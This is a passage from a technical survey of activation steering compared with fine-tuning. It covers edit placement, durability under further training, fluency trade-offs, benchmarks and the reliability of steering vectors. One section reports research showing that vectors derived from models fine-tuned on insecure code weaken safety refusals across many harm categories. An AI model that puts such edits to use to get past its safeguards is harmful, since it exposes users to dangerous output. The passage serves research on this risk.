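### Which parts of a weight change an edit can copy

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask where in a layer an edit should go if it is to imitate fine-tuning. They start with the feed-forward network, often called the MLP, in the form that most current models use:

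MLP(h) = W_d·m, where m = φ(W_g·h) ⊙ (W_u·h)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and φ is a nonlinear function. One matrix, W_g, decides how far each number from W_u passes through, and W_d converts the result into an update to the stream. If fine-tuning changes all three matrices slightly, the output changes by approximately

ΔW_d·m + W_d[p ⊙ (ΔW_g·h) + q ⊙ (ΔW_u·h)]

where p and q are lists that depend on h and the old weights. An edit that adds Δh to the network's input changes the output by approximately

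W_d[p ⊙ (W_g·Δh) + q ⊙ (W_u·Δh)]

The brackets have the same form, with W_g·Δh in place of ΔW_g·h and W_u·Δh in place of ΔW_u·h. An edit before the MLP has no counterpart to ΔW_d·m, the part that comes from retraining the last matrix. An edit after the MLP can supply this term too, because it adds to the output directly. For any single input, an edit before the MLP might still produce the same output, but it is hard to find one simple rule that gives the right edit for every input.

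An edit placed after the whole layer, or block, covers more than one placed after the MLP. The state there is the sum of the incoming state, the attention update and the MLP's output. Adding a fixed vector to the MLP's output has the same effect as adding it to this sum. Placement matters for an input-dependent edit, because after the MLP it can depend only on the MLP's output. If that output were zero for some tokens, the edit would be the same for all of them, even if their hidden states differed. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the output of the whole block.

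Adila and colleagues prove that a linear edit after the block can exactly copy any linear edit after the MLP if the MLP writes in directions that the rest of the stream does not use. If the directions overlap, the copy has some error, which stays small as long as the MLP keeps similar examples similar.

Changes to attention are harder to copy. Retrained attention weights can fetch information from an earlier token that the original model ignored, but this kind of edit reads only the state of the token it changes. Adila and colleagues base their argument on an ideal edit, the fine-tuned hidden state minus the original one. That difference exists for every token by definition, but only experiments can show whether a low-rank formula can compute it from the original state.

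### How close post-block edits came

The tested edit is h' = h + W₂W₁h with a rank of 8, which is DiReFT without the constant, applied in every layer. It was trained on six tasks: BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage), Winogrande (choosing one of two words to complete a sentence), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K and AQuA (mathematical word problems), and ListOps (evaluating long nested expressions). The table gives each method's average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

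| Model | LoRA | ReFT in every layer | Post-block edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 |

On these models, the edit scored within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04% as many parameters as the model contains. On the fourth and largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, it trained 0.02% as many and did slightly better than full fine-tuning on BoolQ, Winogrande and ListOps. ReFT edited only prompt tokens in these runs, which may explain part of its deficit.

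Adila and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms LoRA, but on Qwen3-4B, LoRA's average score was 1.7 points higher. Its lead on that model was larger on ListOps (3.1 points) and Winogrande (2.4 points).

A fixed vector in every layer trailed full fine-tuning by roughly 1.5 to 5 points on average. So on these tasks, the constant Δb produced most of the gain, and the low-rank term closed most of the remaining gap. On Winogrande, linear and nonlinear edits performed about equally well in Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more. This is evidence against the view that edits must be nonlinear, at least when they are trained on one task and applied in every layer.

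Full fine-tuning sometimes set a low standard. Winogrande questions have two options, so guessing scores about 50%. Gemma-3-1B scored 51.4% after full fine-tuning and 50.8% with the edit, so neither had learned the task. The main comparison also leaves out the unedited models, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning improved them. Each score for full fine-tuning comes from a single run, while the edits' scores are averages of five runs.

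Trained edits also performed about as well as fine-tuning in open-ended instruction following. Adila and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 instructions and had its answers judged against GPT-4 Turbo's. Its answers won 11.5% of the time after full fine-tuning, 11.3% with a nonlinear edit, 11.0% with a linear edit and 10.5% with LoRA. The standard errors were about half a point, so these results give little basis for ranking the methods.

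### A limit on linear edits

Adila and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning weights and editing hidden states are not interchangeable. For example, a layer whose state is a single number x might output x + ReLU(x), where x is the state carried forward and ReLU(x) is the layer's update. For x = 2 the output is 4, and for x = −2 it is −2. Fine-tuning the layer's last matrix scales only the update, giving x + αReLU(x), while an edit after the layer scales the whole output, giving β(x + ReLU(x)).

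| Change | Formula | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x + ReLU(x) | 4 | −2 |
| Reweight the update | x + 2ReLU(x) | 6 | −2 |
| Scale the whole output | 2(x + ReLU(x)) | 8 | −4 |
| Both | 2(x + 0.5ReLU(x)) | 6 | −4 |

Scaling alone cannot produce (6, −2), because getting from 4 to 6 requires β = 1.5, which turns −2 into −3. Reweighting alone cannot produce (8, −4), because ReLU(−2) is zero, so the second output stays at −2 whatever α is. Producing (6, −4) requires both changes.

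The example depends on the edit having no constant term. With a constant term, the edit (4/3)(x + ReLU(x)) + 2/3 gives exactly 6 and −2, but it still differs from reweighting at x = 0, where reweighting gives 0 and the edit gives 2/3. A nonlinear edit could match reweighting at every input, because x + ReLU(x) is different for every x and the edit could map each value to the correct output.

The proof also assumes that the computation inside the update stays fixed, whereas full fine-tuning can change both that computation and other layers. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, the carried state and the update may point in different directions, which would let a linear edit treat them separately. Adila and colleagues say this may require very large coefficients.

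### Training both together

The last row of the table suggests training a weight change and an edit at once. Done simply, this brought little improvement, because both parts learned the same thing. Early in training, each part moves in whatever direction reduces the current error fastest, and on Winogrande the two directions nearly coincided. Adila and colleagues therefore force them apart. If the columns of V are a set of perpendicular, length-one directions spanning everything that LoRA's matrix B can write, they replace the edit's output matrix by

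W₂ → (I − VVᵀ)W₂

This removes the part of the edit that LoRA could already produce. For example, if LoRA writes only along (1, 0), an edit that would have added (3, 4) now adds only (0, 4).

They report gains of up to 3.8 points over either method alone. The largest gain is on BoolQ with Llama-3.2-1B, where joint training scored 88.5%, a rank-8 LoRA 84.7% and an edit alone 86.2%, so the gain over the better of the two methods is 2.3 points. A rank-16 LoRA scored 88.4% on the same test. This is a fairer comparison because the larger LoRA and joint training train similar numbers of parameters, equal to 0.90% and 0.79% of the model's parameter count. Across nine combinations of model and task, joint training beat the larger LoRA five times, by at most 0.6 points, tied once and lost three times. One of those losses was by 5 points, on a task where results varied widely between runs. In theory,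 the two methods together can express more than either alone, but the measured benefit over a somewhat larger LoRA is close to zero.

### What "matching" means

In these experiments, an edit matches fine-tuning if it reaches about the same accuracy on test questions from the tasks it was trained on. Two models with equal accuracy can still miss different questions or behave differently on other tasks. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that they did not comprehensively study side effects or shifts in the kind of input, and that their derivation may fail for large changes. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) similarly claims that vectors trained on mathematics nearly match fine-tuning.

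The edits that match fine-tuning also lack much of what made steering vectors attractive. A mean-difference vector takes minutes to compute from at most a few hundred examples. Training the post-block edits required between about 1,100 (ARC-Challenge) and 97,000 (AQuA) labelled questions, a search over learning rates, and gradients computed through the whole model.

Few operators would notice the storage that trained edits save over a LoRA. For a model with a billion weights, an edit with about 400,000 parameters (0.04%) takes up 0.8 megabytes, while the LoRA in the comparison takes up about 9 megabytes. Unlike a LoRA, a post-block edit has no weight matrix to merge into, so it normally has to run as an extra step in every layer.

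### Steering as a kind of adaptation

Ostermann and colleagues defend steering differently, by defining adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements. Whether the method changes weights, inputs or hidden states is secondary, so they count steering as adaptation alongside fine-tuning and prompting. They compare the weights to a landscape of possible behaviours, and each run of the model to a path through it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

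They compare the methods on eight criteria, including reliability, specificity (leaving other behaviour alone), data efficiency and reversibility. They conclude that steering is specific, efficient and easy to reverse, but that its guarantees are all weaker. They therefore recommend retraining the weights for changes that should be permanent and apply everywhere, prompting for quick experiments, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on context.

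Ostermann and colleagues call for testing steering and fine-tuning on the same benchmarks, and the functional definition is a good reason to do so. The definition is weaker support for treating steering as a distinct kind of adaptation. If mechanism is secondary, the location of a change cannot distinguish steering from fine-tuning, and the formula ΔW·h + Δb makes the two even harder to separate. One result they cite for combining edits, on task vectors, actually concerns sums of weight changes.

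Ostermann and colleagues also define steering broadly. They count ReFT, which needs gradients, as steering, yet they list not having to compute gradients among steering's advantages. In these experiments, the computed vectors take little compute and the trained edits nearly match fine-tuning, but no method does both. Ostermann and colleagues ran no new experiments and describe their ratings as indicative.

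### Writing an edit into the weights

Some edits can become weight changes outright. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, start with an edit that amplifies whatever amount of a direction d is already present. If W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and d has length one, the new matrix is

W' = W + a·ddᵀW

Adding a·ddᵀWz to the output Wz scales its component along the unit vector d by 1 + a. With d = (1, 0) and a = 0.5, an output of (3, 4) becomes (4.5, 4), while (0, 4) is unchanged. The same edit can be made by adding a·ddᵀW to W. This correction is the product of one column and one row, so it is a rank-1 LoRA that requires no training. A steering vector is the same for every input z, so it has to be added as a bias and can't be folded into W.

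A developer could use this method to build a behaviour into a model before release, but others may then fine-tune the model. Glass and colleagues tested how this affects the behaviour in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For brevity, one of their target behaviours, they found a direction by comparing prompts that ask for brief answers with prompts that ask for long ones, and wrote it into the weights with a separate strength for each layer. They then fine-tuned all the weights in two ways, by imitating example answers from a general dataset and by reinforcement learning from a model of human preferences. The table gives the average length in tokens of answers to 300 questions that ended with a request for a very brief summary.

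| Model | Original | With edit | Then imitation | Then reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

All the models stayed brief after reinforcement learning. After imitation, the brevity was unchanged or stronger in the three Llama models, partly reversed in Qwen3-14B and gone in SOLAR-10.7B. On average, the models kept 73% of the shortening after imitation and 103% after reinforcement learning. The other target, a change to how often models refuse requests, reverted much further under imitation, probably because the dataset contained some examples that conflicted with it.

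The weights do not show the same reversal. Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the matrices write along d and computed the share of the edit that fine-tuning had undone, where 0 means none and 1 means all. The mean over all 20 runs was 0.004. For brevity after imitation, the share never exceeded 0.001, even in SOLAR-10.7B, whose answers had returned to their original length. Across the runs, how far the behaviour reverted did not correlate significantly with how much of the edit was undone.

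Fine-tuning changed the weights about three times as much along d as along a random direction, but the changes along d were almost at right angles to the pattern that would have reversed the edit. Glass and colleagues infer that fine-tuning bypassed the edit through other routes, but they did not trace those routes.

A simpler explanation for the brevity result may be that this training data lengthens SOLAR's answers with or without an edit. To rule out the possibility that reinforcement learning alone shortens answers, the researchers trained the original models the same way. Answers averaged 95.9 tokens, against 59.4 with the edit. They do not report the equivalent test for imitation.

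A developer who builds an edit into the weights therefore has to measure the behaviour again after any further training, since finding the edit still in the weights is little evidence that the behaviour has survived. Developers who can apply the edit at run time can also recompute the direction from the fine-tuned model. Glass and colleagues did not run the same tests on models trained to be brief, so it is unknown whether an edit written into the weights is less durable than ordinary fine-tuning.

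## Does stronger control cost fluency and ability?

The comparisons with fine-tuning mostly measured accuracy on the trained task, which leaves open what else an edit changes. This matters because most edits have an adjustable strength, and increasing it tends to degrade the generated text.

Strong edits can hurt fluency and ability partly because each layer rescales the hidden state before using it, so a large push in one direction shrinks everything else in the state. Suppose the state is (3, 4), where the first coordinate measures cheerfulness and the second represents the topic of the question. Adding 20 to the first coordinate gives (23, 4). Rescaling this to the original length of 5 gives (4.93, 0.86), which leaves less than a quarter of the topic signal.

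Damage can also build up over an answer, since a garbled word becomes part of the model's input for later words. Vogels and colleagues note that stronger edits are tolerable when the answer is a single token, but repeated strong edits can make longer text collapse.

### Preference and utility

When text breaks down, a judge can no longer tell which way the model was leaning. *Why Steering Works* therefore measures control and competence separately, using probabilities instead of finished text. For each request, the researchers take one answer that shows the wanted behaviour (A₊) and a matching answer that shows its opposite (A₋), such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They define

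preference = log P(A₊) − log P(A₋)

utility = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

Preference measures which of the two answers the model is more likely to give, and utility measures how likely it is to give either of them instead of something else. The table shows a made-up example.

| Strength | P(A₊) | P(A₋) | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 | −1.39 | −2.20 |
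| Moderate | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.39 | −2.20 |
| High | 0.009 | 0.001 | 2.20 | −4.60 |

The moderate edit reverses the preference with no trade-off. The strong edit raises the preference further but lowers the probability of the wanted answer from 0.02 with no edit to 0.009.

Utility here is measured only on the two prepared answers, so a model that switches to a different but equally good review also loses utility. The definitions assume that the model's competence at the task is the same for both answers.

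The researchers trained three kinds of change in one layer each of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B: a steering vector, a LoRA, and an unrestricted change to a single weight matrix, which they call local weight training. They then multiplied each change by a range of positive and negative factors. The tests covered psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench.

All three kinds of change produced similarly shaped curves. Preference rose almost linearly at small strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions before levelling off. Part of the loss of utility therefore seems to come from the strength of the change rather than from editing hidden states as such.

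The similarity is limited evidence about fine-tuning in general. Both weight changes were in a matrix that writes to the residual stream, so they acted in much the same place as the vector, whereas ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes over many layers. Developers also usually run a LoRA at the strength they trained it at, so the far ends of these curves have little bearing on normal use.

### The off-manifold hypothesis

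*Why Steering Works* explains the curves with the hypothesis that, during training, the hidden states for ordinary text concentrate in a small region of the space, called a manifold. Later layers learn to handle states from that region. A steering vector moves a state along a straight line, and a long enough move takes it outside the region, where later layers may handle it badly.

The researchers describe this loss of reliability with a factor D that depends on the strength m:

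D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)⁻ᵖ

Here m₀ is the strength at which the state comes closest to the usual region, L sets how much further it can move before reliability drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three. The two measures then become

preference = (αm + β)·D(m) + b

utility = β′·D(m) + b′

where α is the gain in preference per unit of strength and the other letters are constants. Only preference contains the term αm, because the hypothesis assumes that the push has no direct effect on competence.

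With m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, D is 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4. If α = 1 and the constants are zero, preference at those strengths is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Past strength 2, the loss in reliability outweighs the gain from pushing further in the chosen direction. With p = 0.5, preference would level off instead of falling.

In most settings, these formulas account for more than 95% of the variation in the measurements, although one fit to test examples accounted for only 70%. This is weaker support than it seems, because the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers and the utility formula has eight, enough to follow many smooth curves with a single hump. The fits also use only strengths and log-odds, with no measured distance from the usual region. The curves might look the same if the damage came simply from a large vector crowding out other information.

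In some cases, utility rose slightly at small editing strengths. The researchers suggest that the unedited state is not always the best one for the task.

### Edited states that match no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that an edited hidden state almost surely differs from every state that a prompt could produce, but this may not settle whether stronger control reduces fluency and ability.

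A model has a finite vocabulary, so one could number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt gives one state at a given layer and position, so the reachable states form a countable set, which has no volume. A randomly drawn vector therefore has zero probability of moving one of these states exactly onto another.

Researchers compute steering vectors from the model itself, so the vectors are not random. To cover mean-difference vectors, the proof instead treats the model's initial weights as random. The distance between an edited state and a given prompt's state is then a very smooth function of those weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights for which the distance is not zero. An earlier result lets them extend the conclusion to trained models. Even if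 someone designs a vector to match another prompt's state exactly, the two sequences almost surely separate at the next token.

This is a much weaker statement than the off-manifold hypothesis because it doesn't involve distances. For example, randomly shifting a fraction along the number line almost surely gives a number that is not a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, the proof applies even to a vector too weak to change any word of the output, so it can't be used to distinguish harmless edits from ruinous ones. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. They also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, so a sufficiently small edit would be lost.

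In experiments on three models with up to about 1 billion parameters, they tried to recover prompts from hidden states by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. This worked for unedited states, but for edited states it always failed at the first token because no token gave a close match. When they instead accepted the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt. Editing had therefore moved the states well away from those of any prompt of the same length, but the original prompt was usually still the nearest.

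The proof also covers only hidden states, not text, so a prompt might produce the same answer as an edit through different hidden states. When Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 worked examples of the steered behaviour into the prompt, the model sometimes began to show that behaviour, while its hidden states moved further from the edited ones. They rightly caution that success with an edit does not show that an ordinary user could get the same result by prompting.

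### A test of 23 methods

The broadest measurements of damage come from SteerScope, a set of tests that *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced in October 2026. It covers 19 activation edits and four other methods (two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning) on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

Of its 15 measures, one scores the target effect, which is how clearly an answer expresses the wanted concept. Eleven cover side effects:

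- relevance to the question and fluency
- knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics and truthfulness
- obedience to precise instructions
- two forms of social bias
- refusal of harmful requests, and needless refusal of harmless ones

The last three measure how well the effect transfers to other languages and how much it depends on the number and choice of training examples.

To get a single figure for side effects, the researchers divide each loss by the range of its scale and average the eleven results. For example, if relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 2, the scaled loss is 0.4/2 = 0.2. If accuracy in mathematics also falls from 60% to 50%, and nothing else changes, the average is (0.2 + 0.1)/11 = 0.027. Improvements count as negative losses, so they can cancel damage elsewhere.

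Like AxBench, SteerScope uses 500 concepts with 72 pairs of responses each. In SteerScope, one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote both responses in each pair to the same instruction, which removes the mismatch that may have hurt mean difference's results in AxBench. Mean difference still did poorly, so that mismatch cannot have been its only problem.

No activation edit, at any strength tested on either model, achieved a larger target effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. The strongest competitor to prompting, the gated edit that Heyman and Vandeputte apply in every layer, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, while increasing total side effects by 0.11 and 0.12 respectively. It beat prompting on AxBench's overall score, which measures side effects only on relevance and fluency.

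The next table shows changes in three scores, each on a scale of 0 to 2, relative to the unedited 9-billion-parameter model on English questions. DeepSeek composed the written prompt separately for each concept. The fixed prompt uses the same sentence every time, an instruction to bring in the concept even where it makes no sense.

| Method | Gain in target effect | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
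|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| Gated edit, every layer | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS vector | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Forceful control made the output worse with every method. The fixed prompt made answers less relevant to the question, as the edits did, although the text stayed fluent. LoRA and full fine-tuning also reduced fluency. The gated edit affected the target concept nearly as strongly as the fixed prompt, with less than half the loss of relevance, so it is a reasonable choice for an operator who needs more of a concept than a well-written prompt produces.

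Trained edits generally had better trade-offs than computed ones. ODESteer, the nonlinear method that did so well on TruthfulQA, raised the concept score by only about 0.05 on each model.

The total for side effects depends on how its measures are weighted. With equal weights, easy mathematics counts as much as fluency, and the two bias measures together count double. To test how much the weighting matters, the researchers drew a million random sets of weights. When all weightings were equally likely, in more than 99.8% of draws on both models no other method had both a larger target effect and fewer side effects than prompting. When the draws concentrated the weight on a few measures, some other method beat prompting on both in 11% of draws on the smaller model and 8% on the larger. An operator who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find another method better than prompting.

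The results for full fine-tuning and FLAS have further limits. The researchers ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, and the table above covers 15 of them. They trained FLAS on only 500 concepts, far fewer than the thousands it needs to overtake prompting, so its results here may understate what it can do.

On the smaller model, weak edits along certain concept directions raised accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Edits in the opposite direction gave no gain or lowered accuracy. Because the effect depended on direction, the researchers suspect that it came from overlap between the concepts and something the test requires, not from a general benefit of mild disturbance.

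The methods also differed in how much data they needed. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, the gated edit still raised the overall score on the larger model by 0.91, while LoRA raised it by only 0.09. Prompting, which needs no examples, raised it by 1.06. On the smaller model, the gated edit's gain of 0.63 typically varied by about 0.12 depending on which 24 examples were used.

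### Side effects in other languages

SteerScope also tested the methods, trained on English, with questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. It used 50 concepts, leaving out those about code or mathematics. It measured retention, which is the average gain in overall score in the four languages divided by the gain in English. On the smaller model, for example, mean difference gained 0.219 in English and an average of 0.101 in the other four languages, a retention of 0.46.

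| Method | Retention, 2B model | Retention, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Gated edit, every layer | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| RePS vector | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Mean difference did worse in the other languages because its side effects grew. On the smaller model, it raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the others, and its loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Most other methods followed the same pattern. An operator who tunes the strength in English and checks only for the target behaviour in other languages would miss these losses.

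FLAS was an exception, as its gain in concept score fell from 1.06 to 0.47, so the effect itself carried over poorly to the other languages. The methods differed much less on the larger model, perhaps because it already handles those languages better.

### Changes in related behaviour

Averages over hundreds of mostly harmless concepts can hide the effect of a single vector. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it behave badly in areas unrelated to code, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector could cause the same behavior.

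They fine-tuned six models on coding requests answered with insecure programs. They then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same requests, without the answers, and averaged the difference between their hidden states. To make the edited version, they added this average difference to the original model's hidden states at strength 3, in selected layers. For 313 harmful requests, the table shows the percentage of answers that a judge rated both harmful and coherent.

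| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

The edited models did worse than the fine-tuned ones in every case, and the order was the same on a second set of harmful requests. On Qwen3.5-27B, harmful answers became more common in all 16 categories covered by the two sets, including malware, which is closely related to insecure code, but also disinformation and financial advice. Vectors derived from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice had similar effects on Qwen3.5-27B. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code caused no comparable rise, so the unsafe training data was responsible rather than steering in general.

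Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning it came from. But the comparison is uneven, because a strength of 3 triples the average difference between the two models. In separate tests on Qwen3.5-27B, steering at strength 1 produced harmful answers to only 0.3% of requests. The curves in *Why Steering Works* suggest that scaling up the fine-tuned weight change might have made the fine-tuned model worse too.

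The same series shows why a safety score needs a measure of coherence beside it. Harmful answers rose to 37% at strength 2.5, then disappeared at strength 5 because the model had stopped making sense, not because it had become safe again. Average coherence had dropped from 94 to 4 out of 100, and only four of the 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

Earlier work used "misalignment" mainly for models that give harmful answers to innocent, open-ended questions, even while they still refuse harmful requests. Cao and colleagues tested for misalignment only with harmful requests, so their results mainly show weakened safeguards. This side effect is serious in itself, and other researchers have found it with vectors built for harmless purposes.

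### Limiting the damage

If edits do damage by pushing hidden states out of their usual region, an edit could be limited to keep them inside it. Vogels and colleagues record hidden states for prompts that already show the wanted behaviour and reduce these states to their main components. They then measure each state's distance from the centre in units of the normal spread in that direction, and set the limit at the distance that contains 95% of the states. For each new state, they solve a quadratic equation to find the largest edit strength that keeps it within this limit.

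Suppose the usual states in one dimension centre on 10 and the limit is 4 units either way. A state at 4 can then move up by 10, to 14, while a state at 13 can move up by only 1. If no strength brings a state inside the limit, the method uses the strength that brings it closest.

Varying the strength within a limit gave the best average control on open-ended text for all six models tested. Its score for how many unwanted answers it corrected averaged 0.55, compared with 0.32 for a fixed vector at strength 1. Its perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, averaged 4.8, compared with 4.3 for the fixed vector and 7.7 for an earlier method that varies the strength without a limit. The earlier method sometimes produced gibberish. The limit prevented this collapse, but greater control still came with slightly less natural text.

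It remains unclear whether the limited edit helps because it keeps hidden states in their usual region. On the dataset where the earlier method collapsed, that method's average strength on Gemma-2-2B was more than twice the limited edit's (0.28 against 0.12). On another dataset, its strength was slightly lower than the limited edit's, and so was its perplexity. Both results would also make sense if weaker edits do less harm.

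Another approach builds the trade-off into training. *Why Steering Works* proposes a loss with a term for each goal:

loss = λ₊ℓ₊ + λ₋ℓ₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (ℓ₋ − ℓ₊))

Here ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the negative log probabilities of the two prepared answers, and λ₊, λ₋ and γ are weights. The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term raises preference until it reaches a margin θ, then has no further effect. With steering vectors on Gemma-2-9B, this loss gave an overall AxBench score of 1.65, compared with 1.56 for RePS. The two methods scored almost the same on Qwen2.5-7B, and RePS scored slightly higher for both kinds of weight change on Gemma. Each score is based on only 80 test questions, so the smaller differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

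Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, change the part of the model that receives the edit. Individual numbers inside a feed-forward network often respond to several concepts, so a push meant for one can disturb others. Yu and colleagues replace the network in one layer with a wider one in which few numbers are active at a time. They train the replacement towards three goals:

- with steering on, the target behaviour should become stronger
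- with steering on, answers to a set of harmful requests should stay close to those of the original model
- with steering off, all outputs should stay close to the original

They then freeze the replacement and fit an ordinary steering vector for corrigibility inside it. With a trained vector, the share of harmful requests that the steered model carried out fell from 42% to 14% on Gemma-3-4B and from 35% to 13% on Gemma-3-12B. These requests came from three datasets left out of training. On Llama-3.1-8B, control of corrigibility also improved, from 74% to 85%. With mean-difference vectors, the replacement also reduced harmful answers on all three models, but its effect on control varied.

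The method protects only the abilities the researchers chose. To protect others, a developer would have to name them in advance and supply examples of them. The method also loses much of the simplicity of steering, because it requires training a new component and changing the model's weights.

Good forecasts would let an operator avoid harmful steering strengths without trying each one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) predicts how steering changes the probability of the target behaviour. In its model, steering and worked examples in the prompt each add to the log-odds of the behaviour, with steering adding an amount proportional to its strength. If the log-odds start at −4 and each unit of strength adds 2, the probability rises from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88% over three units. Small changes in strength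 can therefore cause sudden changes in behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

Those tests used yes-or-no questions about personality, whose answers are too short to become incoherent, so they predict only the wanted effect. The utility curves from *Why Steering Works* could in principle predict the damage as well, if a curve fitted at a few strengths also held at other strengths. The paper fitted them only to strengths it had already measured. For now, an operator has to generate text at each candidate strength and check it for damage.

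## Do the effects hold on new inputs, models and tasks?

An edit that does little damage is still of limited use if it works only on inputs like those it was tested on. It may fail on another question of the same kind, or on one with different wording or subject matter. The method may also fail on another model, and an edit that works for a single answer may fail partway through a task with many steps.

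### Inputs pushed the wrong way

A vector can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some inputs. Suppose a researcher tests a vector on nine yes-or-no questions, measuring the gap between the model's scores for the wanted answer and the other answer before the softmax. The vector raises this gap by 2 on six questions and lowers it by 1 on the other three, so the average change is (6 × 2 − 3 × 1)/9 = 1. Whether the model's answer changes on those three questions depends on how large the gap was to begin with. A drop from 3 to 2 leaves the wanted answer ahead, but a drop from 0.5 to −0.5 puts the other answer ahead.

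Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to document this pattern systematically, using mean-difference vectors. According to Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), they also found that some behaviours could not be steered and that vectors often failed to carry over when the prompt changed.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. For each set, they computed a mean-difference vector from 250 examples, added it at the 13th layer with a strength of 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. On about a third of all test questions, the vector shifted the model away from the intended behaviour. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to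 50% for the least reliable.

Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues varied whether the prompt already contained the answer, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and whether five worked examples came first. They tested seven of the eight possible combinations, leaving out the one that makes the positive and negative prompts identical. All seven had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one type of prompt was usually hard to steer with the others.

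The vectors differed much more than their effects did. Vectors from the same questions but different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. The test questions always had the same format, so this experiment does not show how well a vector works on questions with new wording.

### Agreement and separation

Success depended more on the behaviour than on the training prompt, so Braun and colleagues looked for differences in the hidden states. They found two properties of the training examples that predict success, and the thesis defines both in full.

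One measure is agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the paired differences averaged to make it. For example, the differences (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) average to (0.9, 0.3), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with that average. The differences (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) average to (0.1, 0.3), and each has a cosine of only 0.32 with that average.

The other property is separation along the steering vector. It divides the distance between the two groups' averages by the typical spread within each group:

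d' = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

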